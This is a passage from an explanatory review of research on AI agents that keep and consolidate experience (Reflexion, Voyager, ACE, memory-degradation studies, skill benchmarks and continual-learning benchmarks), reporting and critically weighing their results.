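An agent might note that one project's tests need Redis, which is a fact about that project. It could learn more from the same experience by writing down a lesson that applies elsewhere, for example that a missing service is a more likely cause than a bug when every test fails at once. Writing such a lesson is harder than storing a fact, because the model has to work out which part of the experience mattered and where else it would matter. Rewriting records of past attempts into shorter, more general lessons is called consolidation.

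### Four methods and their first results

Later studies often build on or test four methods published between 2023 and 2025. The simplest is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), in which a model attempts a task and an evaluator decides whether the attempt worked. After a failure, a model reads the record and writes a short comment on what went wrong. The system adds the comment to the input for the next attempt at the same task, and keeps at most three comments.

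In one text-based household game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from the desk that held the lamp, moved to another desk, and failed to use the lamp from there. It then wrote a comment giving the lamp's location and a plan to start there, and its second attempt succeeded.

With this method, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 attempts, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without writing comments. The comparison is fair because both agents could retry. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%. In the household tasks, however, the agent was always retrying a task it had already failed, and the most useful part of its comment about the lamp would not help in any other room.

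The comments helped only when something reliable had checked the attempt first. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without help and 68% when it wrote its own tests and then commented on the failures. When it commented without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell which programs were already correct and made harmful edits to them. Weak tests also hurt performance on a second set of Python problems, where 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong and the agent scored slightly below plain GPT-4.

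*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stores working programs instead of comments. GPT-4 proposes a suitable next task in the game Minecraft, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to do it. The game returns errors and other feedback, such as a message that the agent is two planks short, and GPT-4 revises the program for up to four rounds. If a second instance of GPT-4 judges that the task is done, the system saves the program in a library under a short description. For each new task, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs, and new programs can call old ones.

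Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents and made its first wooden tools 15.3 times as fast. Its skill library contributed almost nothing to that speed, since Voyager needed six rounds of prompting with the library and seven without it, while the best earlier agent needed 92. The library mattered more when the researchers moved Voyager to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks. It needed 18 to 21 rounds per task with the library and 26 to 36 without it. This is close to comparing a stateful run with a reset run, although each figure comes from only three attempts. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 of its attempts at these tasks but succeeded in four of 12 with Voyager's library.

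Web tasks also involve recurring sequences of actions. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent work through a series of web tasks, with a model judging after each one whether it had succeeded. After a success, the agent extracted routines from the record and replaced the details with placeholders, so that a search for dry cat food became a search for any product. Later routines could build on earlier ones. For example, after learning to find a place by name on a map site, the agent used those steps in a longer routine for getting a place's zip code.

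With these routines, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in the WebArena benchmark, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no human-written instructions for the sites. Many WebArena tasks are variants of a single template, so the routines might have helped only with nearly identical tasks. To check this, Wang, Mao and colleagues tested the agent on one task from each template. It still completed 33.2%, while a comparable agent without routines completed 20.5%.

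The fourth method, ACE, was a response to a failure in an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which had the model rewrite its whole memory after every task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a run in which the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

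ACE prevents this by keeping a playbook of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped and how often it did harm. One model attempts the task and marks the items that were useful or misleading. Another reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons, and a third turns them into a few new or corrected items. Ordinary software then merges these in and removes duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole playbook.

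On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, ACE raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.5%. ACE had no access to correct answers during the test, but it did get feedback on whether its code ran. Where such feedback was missing, the results were less consistent. Without correct answers to learn from, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% on labeling figures in financial reports, but raised it by 11 points on a set of financial calculations.

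| Method | What it stores | How it judges an attempt | First reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion (2023) | Comments on failures at the same task | Tests, simple rules or a model | HumanEval: 80% to 91% |
| Voyager (2023) | Working programs | Feedback from the game and a second model | 3.3 times as many items as earlier agents |
| Agent Workflow Memory (2024) | Routines with placeholders | A model's verdict | WebArena: 23.5% to 35.5% |
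| ACE (2025) | A playbook of separate items | Results of running code, or correct answers | AppWorld: 42.4% to 59.5% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than current ones and had more to gain from advice. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) notes that in the first three methods, a model still decides every step, regardless of what the agent has stored.

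### What happens when an agent keeps updating its lessons

The first results came from fairly short runs. An agent that works for months would update its lessons hundreds of times, and each update is a chance to damage them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this in a study first released in May 2026. To make sure that bad experience could not be to blame, they used attempts that had succeeded or supplied the correct solutions. They then varied how the agent used this material:

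- in one pass, the model reads all the records together and writes its lessons once
- in a stream, it reads a few records at a time and updates its lessons after each batch
- with raw records, it writes no general lessons and simply has the past attempts in its input

Their clearest results come from puzzles in which the solver must work out from examples how one colored grid turns into another. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting shapes, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recoloring or mirroring them. Because the researchers built the puzzles, they knew which ones shared a rule and could see when the model mixed them up.

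Without any memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in a set. The researchers then fed the correct solutions to the same puzzles into its memory one at a time, updating the memory after each one, and repeated the cycle. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only about 54% of the puzzles. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the main text gives about 46%. The graph ends at 52.6%, which is ten puzzles out of 19.) When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons in one pass over all 19 solutions, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons.

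If researchers choose puzzles because a model has just solved them all, they should expect a somewhat lower score on a retest, since some of the first successes were lucky. Luck alone can't explain the drop here, because the one-pass condition used the same puzzles and showed no drop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also ran the whole experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory.

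| GPT-5.4's memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The last column overstates the damage, because the researchers chose these puzzles for being solvable without memory. The fall in average success from 55.1% to 38.5% is better evidence of it, since GPT-5.4 had lessons in both cases and only the number of updates differed.

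After the first round, average success had hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. To reach an average of 55.1%, it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons had apparently made it more reliable on most of the puzzles but unable to solve the rest. A user who needs one of those 11 solved couldn't tell this from the average score.

Scores also rose and then fell in other environments. On ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments, the score peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below the score without memory. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, an agent using the routines of Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 after learning from eight examples but only 0.20 after 128, the same as with no memory.

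In these tests the researchers had fixed the update procedure in advance, but a capable agent might manage its memory better if it could decide how to update it. So they ran four models in a coding harness for 400 steps and gave them full control of their memory, with permission to inspect, revise and delete anything in it.

| Model | No memory | Highest score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
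| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

After 400 steps of experience, Claude Sonnet 5 scored eight points higher than it did with no memory, though lower than at its peak. Zhang, Lin and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that every model fell back to its no-memory score or below it. GPT-5.5 did end ten points below its no-memory score. The decline from the peak is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The scores appear to come from 50 test puzzles, in which case GPT-5.5 solved only one more puzzle at its peak than it did with no memory.

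### Keeping the original records

If the updates do the damage, an agent should do better by keeping its records as they are. On the household tasks from the Reflexion study, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with all the past records in its input. It scored 79% with ACE, or 85% if ACE had the correct answers, and 65% with Agent Workflow Memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried seven combinations of model and environment on the household tasks and AppWorld. In five of them, using all the records beat every method that wrote lessons. The exceptions were both on AppWorld, where ACE did best with Claude Haiku 4.5 and, given correct answers, with Qwen3.5-27B. (The records in these tests were summaries, but each summary covered a single attempt.)

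Reflexion, a 2023 paper by Shinn and colleagues, found the opposite. On a set of factual questions, showing the agent a written comment along with its latest attempt raised its score by eight percentage points over showing the attempt alone. The two findings are compatible because a Reflexion comment covers one attempt, and the agent uses it soon afterwards on the same question, without merging it with lessons from other tasks or rewriting it repeatedly.

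Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update to find out which part of the process does the harm. After 400 steps on the puzzles, it scored 43.2% with ordinary updates and 76.6% with the raw records. It scored 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them. When it could only add lessons, it scored 50.0%, but this rose to 70.0% if it also couldn't see its earlier lessons while writing new ones. The researchers call editing the most damaging step, but seeing old lessons while writing new ones lowered the score by about as much, roughly 20 points in each case. No form of lesson-writing matched the raw records, so some information is lost as soon as the model writes its first lesson.

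Hiding the old lessons from the model while it writes new ones may not be enough to keep out old errors if the agent still reads those lessons while it works. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an error can return this way. A faulty lesson influences the agent's next attempt, and the agent then writes a new lesson based on that attempt. Memory now contains the same mistake twice, and the second version looks like independent support for the first.

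Agents that could keep, delete or consolidate each record scored about twice as high as agents that had to consolidate at every step, and they left most records unchanged. Agents that could only keep or delete records did just as well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that an agent should keep the evidence and write general lessons only when there is a good reason to.

Raw records won't be enough on their own, as the researchers admit. After enough months, they will no longer fit in any context window, and searching them will become hard. Padding the input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points in these tests, so length was not what hurt the agents. But an agent with ten thousand past attempts will have to leave most of them out, and a good general lesson would be the best way to carry over what they had in common.

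### Why the lessons become faulty

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the faulty lessons to three mistakes, one of which is grouping unlike cases together. An agent that could keep its raw records took 71 steps, or 568 examples, to collect all six types of puzzle. An agent that has to write a lesson after every eight examples can't wait that long, so it often combines puzzles that follow different rules. Suppose it has seen one puzzle that recolors the largest shape and another that recolors the shapes inside a frame, and the recolored shape was in the middle both times. It could then write a lesson to recolor the middle shape, which fits both examples but isn't the rule for either puzzle.

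The grouping also mattered on the household tasks. The model wrote better lessons when the researchers first sorted the records by type of task, and the lessons got worse faster when a single batch mixed several types. *RIZZ* (2026) proposes keeping a separate playbook for each family of tasks and moving a rule to the shared playbook only if evidence from several families supports it. This could work well for an agent whose jobs fall into obvious types, but something still has to decide which family a new job belongs to.

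Another mistake is to leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies. In some of the household tasks, the agent only has to pick up an object and put it somewhere, while in others it has to clean the object first. A lesson from the simpler tasks might be to take the object straight to its destination, which would be wrong in a cleaning task. The more lessons the model wrote about one type of task, the more they interfered with the other.

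Lessons lose more of their conditions as an agent moves from task to task. On a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a memory that the model kept updating across all the tasks so far collected overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast as a memory of the current task alone, according to a model that labeled the lessons. Updates can also restore a missing condition. In *You Live More Than Once* (2026), which presents a system for revising skills, one update limited an order-confirmation routine to cases where the agent had just placed the order, and left the rest of the routine unchanged.

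The remaining mistake is overfitting, which means learning the details of particular examples instead of what they have in common. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from a single family, it kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, an agent that does the same weekly report 50 times could end up with instructions that fail when someone adds a column to the spreadsheet. This is a problem for learning from experience, because repeated work is where people most expect an agent to improve.

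A single bad entry can do a lot of harm. In one WebShop memory, a routine led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything. The success rate rose when the researchers deleted the routine. A person reading the memory might have missed the problem, since looking at more results is usually sensible for a shopper.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave their agents good records to start with. An agent learning on the job also collects records of its failures, and often it can't tell them from records of its successes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using one agent that answers questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that detects attacks on computer networks. All three retrieve records of similar past tasks and use them as examples.

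The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's answer resembled the old answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the old answer was right, but when the old answer was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the system also stores the new answer, the agent has two bad examples to follow on the next similar task.

The researchers compared four rules for storing records, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini.

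| What the system stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model judges correct | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt did worse than learning nothing, although the difference was very small on the network attack task. Storing only correct attempts did best on all three tasks. The accuracy of the agent working with hospital records rose from 16.9% to 38.9% without new lessons or changes to the model.

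Using a model's judgment instead of the known answer to select attempts gave mixed results. On hospital records it captured most of the gain, but on driving it let in so many bad attempts that the agent did worse than with the starting examples alone. Agent Workflow Memory relies on this kind of judgment. A stronger model would presumably judge better than GPT-4o-mini did, but it would still have to recognize its own bad answers.

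Keeping raw records unmerged protects good experiences from careless rewriting. Checking records solves a different problem, which is that an agent may otherwise use a bad experience as an example.

### Skills written by people and by agents

People who already know the work can also write skills for an agent, and SkillsBench measures how much these skills help. Li and colleagues tried to ensure that the skills taught a method without giving away the answer. Contributors drew on public skills or earlier expertise instead of writing for the benchmark, and automatic checks rejected any skill that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected output.

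The human-curated skills raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Natural science tasks improved most, by 28.8 points. Software engineering improved by 11.6 points and mathematics by 9.7, probably because models learn more about these two fields in training.

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. Each agent used Anthropic's skill-writing tool to prepare for a task and then attempted the task with only the skills it had written.

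| Model and harness | Change with human-curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The records of these runs suggest three reasons. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, sometimes writing the skill took effort away from the task, and sometimes the agent used a skill that was wrong but confidently worded.

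This result is serious evidence against the idea that an agent can improve just by writing itself instructions. But it does not test learning from experience, because the agents wrote the skills before they had attempted anything. They could write down only what they already knew or believed, which they would have had without the written skills.

Even good skills are less useful when the agent has to find them. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (April 2026) collected 34,198 skills from public sources and made the SkillsBench tasks more realistic in steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at each one.

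| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Human-curated skills and an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, with no instruction to load them | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search through the whole collection, with those skills included | 40.1% |
| A search through the collection without them | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

In the last search, none of the skills available to the agent had been chosen for the task. It loaded a skill in only 16% of its runs, and scored three points higher than with no skills. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower than with none, perhaps because they spent effort on instructions that didn't fit the task.

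Li and colleagues say that finding the right skill is usually not the main obstacle. This seems to contradict these results, but the two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues counted a run as using skills if the agent opened at least one of those supplied with the task. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the agent loaded all of them, and Claude did so in 49% of runs when the skills were in its own folder. An agent can find one relevant skill and still miss the one that contains the crucial step.

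Liu and colleagues also argue that some SkillsBench skills are too well suited to their tasks. One task is to find the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days. Together, they come close to a complete solution. If that is typical, the 16.6-point gain is what a user can expect from a skill written for almost exactly the job at hand, and a more general skill would help less.

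An agent can recover some of the loss by rewriting the skills it retrieves. Liu and colleagues let agents explore a task first and then adapt the retrieved skills to it, which helped a good deal when the search had found something relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which comes with no skills of its own, searching and adapting together raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

### Skills that agents improve by practice

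Agents can write much better skills if they get to try them out. In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each SkillsBench task, one for practice and one for the test. Four agents attempt the practice version, each with a different plan. The agent that writes the skill compares the successful and failed attempts and writes down what made the difference. New agents that know nothing about how the skill was written then try to use it, and the writer corrects whatever misled them. A separate reviewer rejects skills that contain details copied from the practice version.

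Claude Opus 4.6 passed 56.9% of the test versions with these skills, compared with 43.6% with human-curated skills and 29.9% with none. It passed 48.2% with the skills produced after one round of practice, so a good part of the gain came from watching other agents use the first draft. With skills written by Anthropic's skill-writing tool, adapted to work with the same practice material, it passed 33.9%.

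The strongest result so far comes from *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which used the same practice and test versions, with the small model GPT-6 Luna running in Codex. In this system, an agent studies the records of practice runs, proposes a change to the skill, states what result would prove the change wrong, and tests the change. A reviewer that hasn't seen the agent's reasoning can reject the change. The agent can try up to four versions of each skill.

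| Skills available to GPT-6 Luna | Pass rate on the test versions |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without practice | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

Self-written skills hurt performance here too, though less than Li and colleagues had found. SkillEvolver no longer beat the human-curated skills, but Skill∞ did, and it kept its lead when the researchers switched to another model (66.5% against 61.2%) or another harness (56.9% against 53.3%).

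Skill∞'s lead over human-curated skills is uneven, however. Human-curated skills were clearly better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. On the five mathematics tasks, Skill∞ scored 92% and human-curated skills scored 40%. Without those five tasks, Skill∞'s overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to a little over one.

In Skill∞, the procedure for improving skills is also written as a skill, so the agent can practice and revise it. In one revision, the agent found that it had accepted a new version of a skill that scored no better than the old one and still failed in the same way. It added a rule to accept a tied version only if the run's record showed progress on the failure the new version was meant to fix.

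To test the revision, the researchers improved the same 83 skills with each procedure. The test score was 55.9% with the original procedure and 60.7% with the revised one. A claim of recursive self-improvement requires this comparison, but the evidence is limited because the agent revised the procedure in one short series of steps and the model's weights never changed. Without the revision, Skill∞ would have scored slightly below the human-curated skills.

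The practice runs gave the agent a great deal of information. An automatic checker scored every attempt, and the agent could read the full record of each one. It could also read the practice task's tests and its reference solution, a worked answer known to be correct. The test version of the task was different, so the agent couldn't simply copy that answer.

One improved skill shows how much this can matter. The task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files and combined ones. During practice, all 60 separate parts passed, but a combined file failed its check. The agent compared its program with the reference solution, saw that they grouped parts by different rules, and added the correct rule to the skill, along with a script that applied it. All five test attempts passed with the new skill, whereas every attempt had failed with the original. The agent could tell from the failed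 check that something was wrong, but it got the rule from the reference solution.

The comparison shows that an agent can turn detailed feedback into a skill that works on a new version of the task, unlike the self-written skills in SkillsBench. It does not show that an agent writes better skills than a person would with the same information, because the people who wrote the human-curated skills were writing for a whole class of problems and did not have the practice versions or their answers.

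Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only work that a program can score reliably. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices and knows the correct totals may meet that condition. But the programmer whose agent designed an export file for a customer's accounting software had no reference solution to give the agent, and she learned that the design was wrong only when the customer's software rejected the file.

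## Whether kept experience improves later work

An agent in daily use has records of its earlier jobs, but no scoring program or worked answers for the next one. If the programmer's agent needs six attempts to write her first export format and only one to write the fourth, it may have learned from the first three, or the fourth may have been easier. A high score doesn't show learning either, because a strong model can do well on every job without learning anything.

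*Continual Learning Exam* shows that a score can provide little evidence of learning. It has 120 series of professional assignments with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one series, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor. The agent first lists the bug fixes the team's version lacks. Later it measures how one of the bugs distorts a counter, adapts the fixes to the old design and writes a notice for customers. Each level draws on results from earlier ones.

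The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels when it had feedback and a second submission. It passed the first level in 103 of the 120 series and the fifth in 28. This drop does not by itself show a failure to learn, because one failed level ends the series and every later level then counts as failed, so the number cannot rise. Among the series in which the agent reached a given level, it passed 66% at the second level, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. The rise up to the fourth level could reflect learning, but the series that got that far are probably the ones that suited the agent best.

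The paper acknowledges that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require a separate comparison with a reset run. Without that comparison, the 47.7% measures how well agents do long professional assignments, but not how much their experience contributed.

### Gain and normalized gain

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in six domains and calculates the gain from experience as the stateful score minus the reset score on the same task.

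A gain in points is hard to compare across tasks, because an agent that already scores 0.95 out of 1 can gain at most 0.05. Normalized gain divides the average gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the average reset score and the maximum:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{reset}}}.$$

For example, if an agent averages 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with its experience, and the maximum is 1.0, the normalized gain is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible improvement. Education researchers have used the same ratio to compare physics classes that start from different levels.

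A system can gain a lot from kept experience and still do poor work. In one domain, agents predict how long patients with a fictional disease will survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest score of the 12 systems there but the largest gain, because its predictions without the notepad were even worse. Asawa and colleagues therefore report a second figure, which compares every system with GPT-5.4 working without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro with its full history gained 6.2% of its own headroom but finished below that baseline.

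### When earlier work contains something the agent needs

Experience should help most when an agent can't do the task properly without it. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 26 short series of tasks for personal assistants. In most series, an early session gives the agent a preference, a procedure or a correction to an old rule. The harness then wipes the conversation, and a later task depends on that information without repeating it. The remaining series start with the information already in the agent's memory and test whether the agent looks there at the right moment. The benchmark runs the later tasks with and without access to the saved material, keeping the prompt, tools and grader the same.

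All seven models did better with access when they ran in the open-source agent Hermes. Their average gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 0.51 to 0.75.

| What the later task requires | Gain across the seven models |
|---|---|
| A remembered fact or preference | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| A corrected rule in place of the old one | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| A multi-step procedure | 0.03 to 0.19 |
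| Looking up stored information unprompted | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The gains in the first two rows are large partly because of the design, since an agent without the saved preference can only guess. They show that an agent can save a fact, find it in a new session and use it. They are weaker evidence that the agent has become better at its job. The gains on procedures come closer to showing that, but they are much smaller.

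The effect of saved material also depends on the software that manages it. Of four agent frameworks running MiniMax-M2.7, three scored 0.12 or 0.13 higher with their saved material than without it. The fourth, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower, with a drop of 0.27 on remembered facts.

The tasks in Continual Learning Bench are harder because nobody tells the agent what is worth remembering. Each domain has a hidden pattern that the agent can work out only from experience. In the sales domain, the agent sees one year of figures from one furniture store at a time and has to forecast five years of demand at three stores. In poker, its opponents follow fixed strategies with weaknesses it can exploit. The other domains are radio monitoring, software bugs, database questions and patient survival.

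The database task shows how the hidden pattern works. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, and the database has cryptic column names and inconsistent units. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15}.$$

A correct answer after three queries scores 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers where the electronics reviews are and which column marks a verified purchase may need only one query for a question that would otherwise take three or four.

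After question 20, the database changes without warning. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old column remains. A query that worked before still runs and returns a plausible price, so the agent gets no error to indicate that its knowledge is out of date. The change also splits some dates into separate columns and marks one table as obsolete.

Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 did best on this task, averaging 0.55 with its history and 0.21 with resets, a normalized gain of 44%. Sonnet 4.6 with its plain conversation history did even better at sales forecasting, where its score rose from 0.43 to 0.83. Agents also learned a lot about the radio channels. They learned very little about the patients or the software projects, and experience made several of them worse at poker. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it started each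 hand fresh, but 115 when it kept a notepad. Across all six domains, the best normalized gain was 25.4%.

Asawa and colleagues describe a failure in the sales domain in which an agent reacted to the latest result and ignored the long-run trend. The agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next round, it decided that this forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same product.

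In the survival domain, an agent had read several earlier studies that measured family history and memory-test scores. The fifteenth study didn't include those variables, so the agent concluded that the 28 patient groups defined by them didn't apply. It gave all 28 the same estimate without using the earlier evidence in its notes.

### Plain history against memory systems

The 25.4% came from the simplest setup, in which Sonnet 4.6 kept the whole conversation. Asawa and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with five ways of keeping experience, which allows a closer comparison.

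| What GPT-5.4 worked with | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| The whole conversation history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, which compacts long conversations | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model updates itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

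Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is clearly true of the playbook and mostly true of the notepad, although the notepad did slightly better than plain history with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Mem0 tied with plain history at the same cost.

The margins of error are also wide, at plus or minus nine points for GPT-5.4 with its history, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers averaged five stateful runs of most systems but ran each reset baseline only once. On individual tasks, the margins for the gain are identical to those for the stateful score, so the margins for the gain don't include the noise in the baseline. The safest conclusion is that none of the memory systems clearly beat keeping the conversation, at least while it still fits in the context window.

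This agrees with the experiments on written lessons, in which raw records usually worked better than anything a model distilled from them. Retrieval can also fail through what *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting, where a fact remains in storage but comes to rank so low in searches that the agent never sees it again.

Stored examples can also hurt one kind of work while helping others. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory methods on ten sets of tasks with older models. With the best method, which groups past attempts by workflow, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 39% to 55% on text-based household and science tasks. On web browsing, its score fell from 48% without memory to between 33% and 34% with each of the four methods. Some of the stored attempts came from another model, GPT-4.1, so the experiment tests whether an agent can use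 a collection of examples more than whether it learns from its own work.

### A faster start on research problems

Kept experience can make later work faster as well as better. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity demand or finding the formula behind a set of numbers. The agents had 30 minutes per problem and could submit any number of solutions. The stateful agent kept its conversation, code and results from one problem to the next. Scores ranged from 0 to 100 and were based on a hidden test set.

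To measure speed and quality together, Qin and colleagues track $b(t)$, the score of the best solution an agent has produced by time $t$, and average it over the time budget $B$:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B b(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose two agents each find a single solution worth 80 points, the first after 10 minutes and the second after 20. Their final results are the same, but $U$ is about 53 for the first and 27 for the second.

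By this measure all five agents did better when they kept their experience. Kimi K3 gained 21.3 points, Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.9, Claude Opus 5 gained 7.5, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.1 and GPT-5.4 gained 3.0. Most of the advantage had disappeared by the deadline:

| Share of the time used | Average lead of the stateful agents |
|---|---|
| 25% | 24.0 points |
| 50% | 15.7 points |
| 75% | 6.5 points |
| 100% | 1.2 points |

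The early lead looks larger than it is because an agent scores zero until it submits something that works. Sonnet 4.6 took 16 minutes on average to produce its first working solution with resets, and under eight when it kept its experience. At the quarter mark, seven and a half minutes in, the comparison is therefore often between a decent solution and none. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at each agent's first working solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a sizable lead, of 6.6 points. For the other four, the difference was within two points of zero.

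So experience mainly helped agents get started. An agent that already has code for loading data, fitting a standard model and saving the result in the right format can submit something within minutes. Given half an hour, the reset agent writes that code too and usually finds an equally good solution.

Sonnet 4.6 is the exception. Its final solutions scored 7.6 points higher on average when it kept its experience. Most of that gain came from two of the nine groups of problems, finding formulas (41 points) and energy forecasts (18.5 points). The average gain across the other seven was about 1.2 points.

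Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, but every other agent did each sequence only once in each condition. They describe the variation as small relative to the overall effects, but GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on the combined measure varied by up to 7.1 points between repetitions. That is more than its average gain of 6.1 points and more than twice GPT-5.4's gain. The large gains of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are therefore much more convincing than those of the other three agents.

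It is also unclear which part of the experience helped. To test this on the energy problems, Qin and colleagues started every session fresh and passed on only written cards. The cards recorded what an agent had tried, what it had concluded and when the conclusion should apply. Each agent got cards from earlier energy problems, cards from unrelated sequences or no cards.

Sonnet 4.6's final solutions scored 14.7 points higher with the relevant cards than with no cards, and 14.9 points higher with unrelated cards. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Unrelated cards may have helped because any set of cards contains general advice about how to run an experiment. With only four problems per model, the runs without cards could also have gone badly by chance. Either way, there is no sign that the relevant lessons improved the final solutions. They did improve the first solution for three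 of the four models, by 2.6 to 5.9 points.

A relevant card can also narrow an agent's search too early. On one forecasting problem, the cards described what looked like the same dataset and named the best method so far. Sonnet 4.6 adopted that method and had a working model in nine minutes. With unrelated cards, it took 21 minutes, tried more approaches and ended with a smaller error (0.543 versus 0.588).

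In one sequence, Opus 5 drew a sensible lesson from a failure but took it too far. It spent the whole first problem on a long test and submitted nothing, so it wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within the first three minutes. On the next problem, it trained a simple model on part of the data, made only two submissions and scored 0.978 out of 1. The reset agent, which had no such rule, combined 11 neural networks and scored 0.998. Other jobs were slowing the computer during this sequence, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

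### Ordinary tasks in one long session

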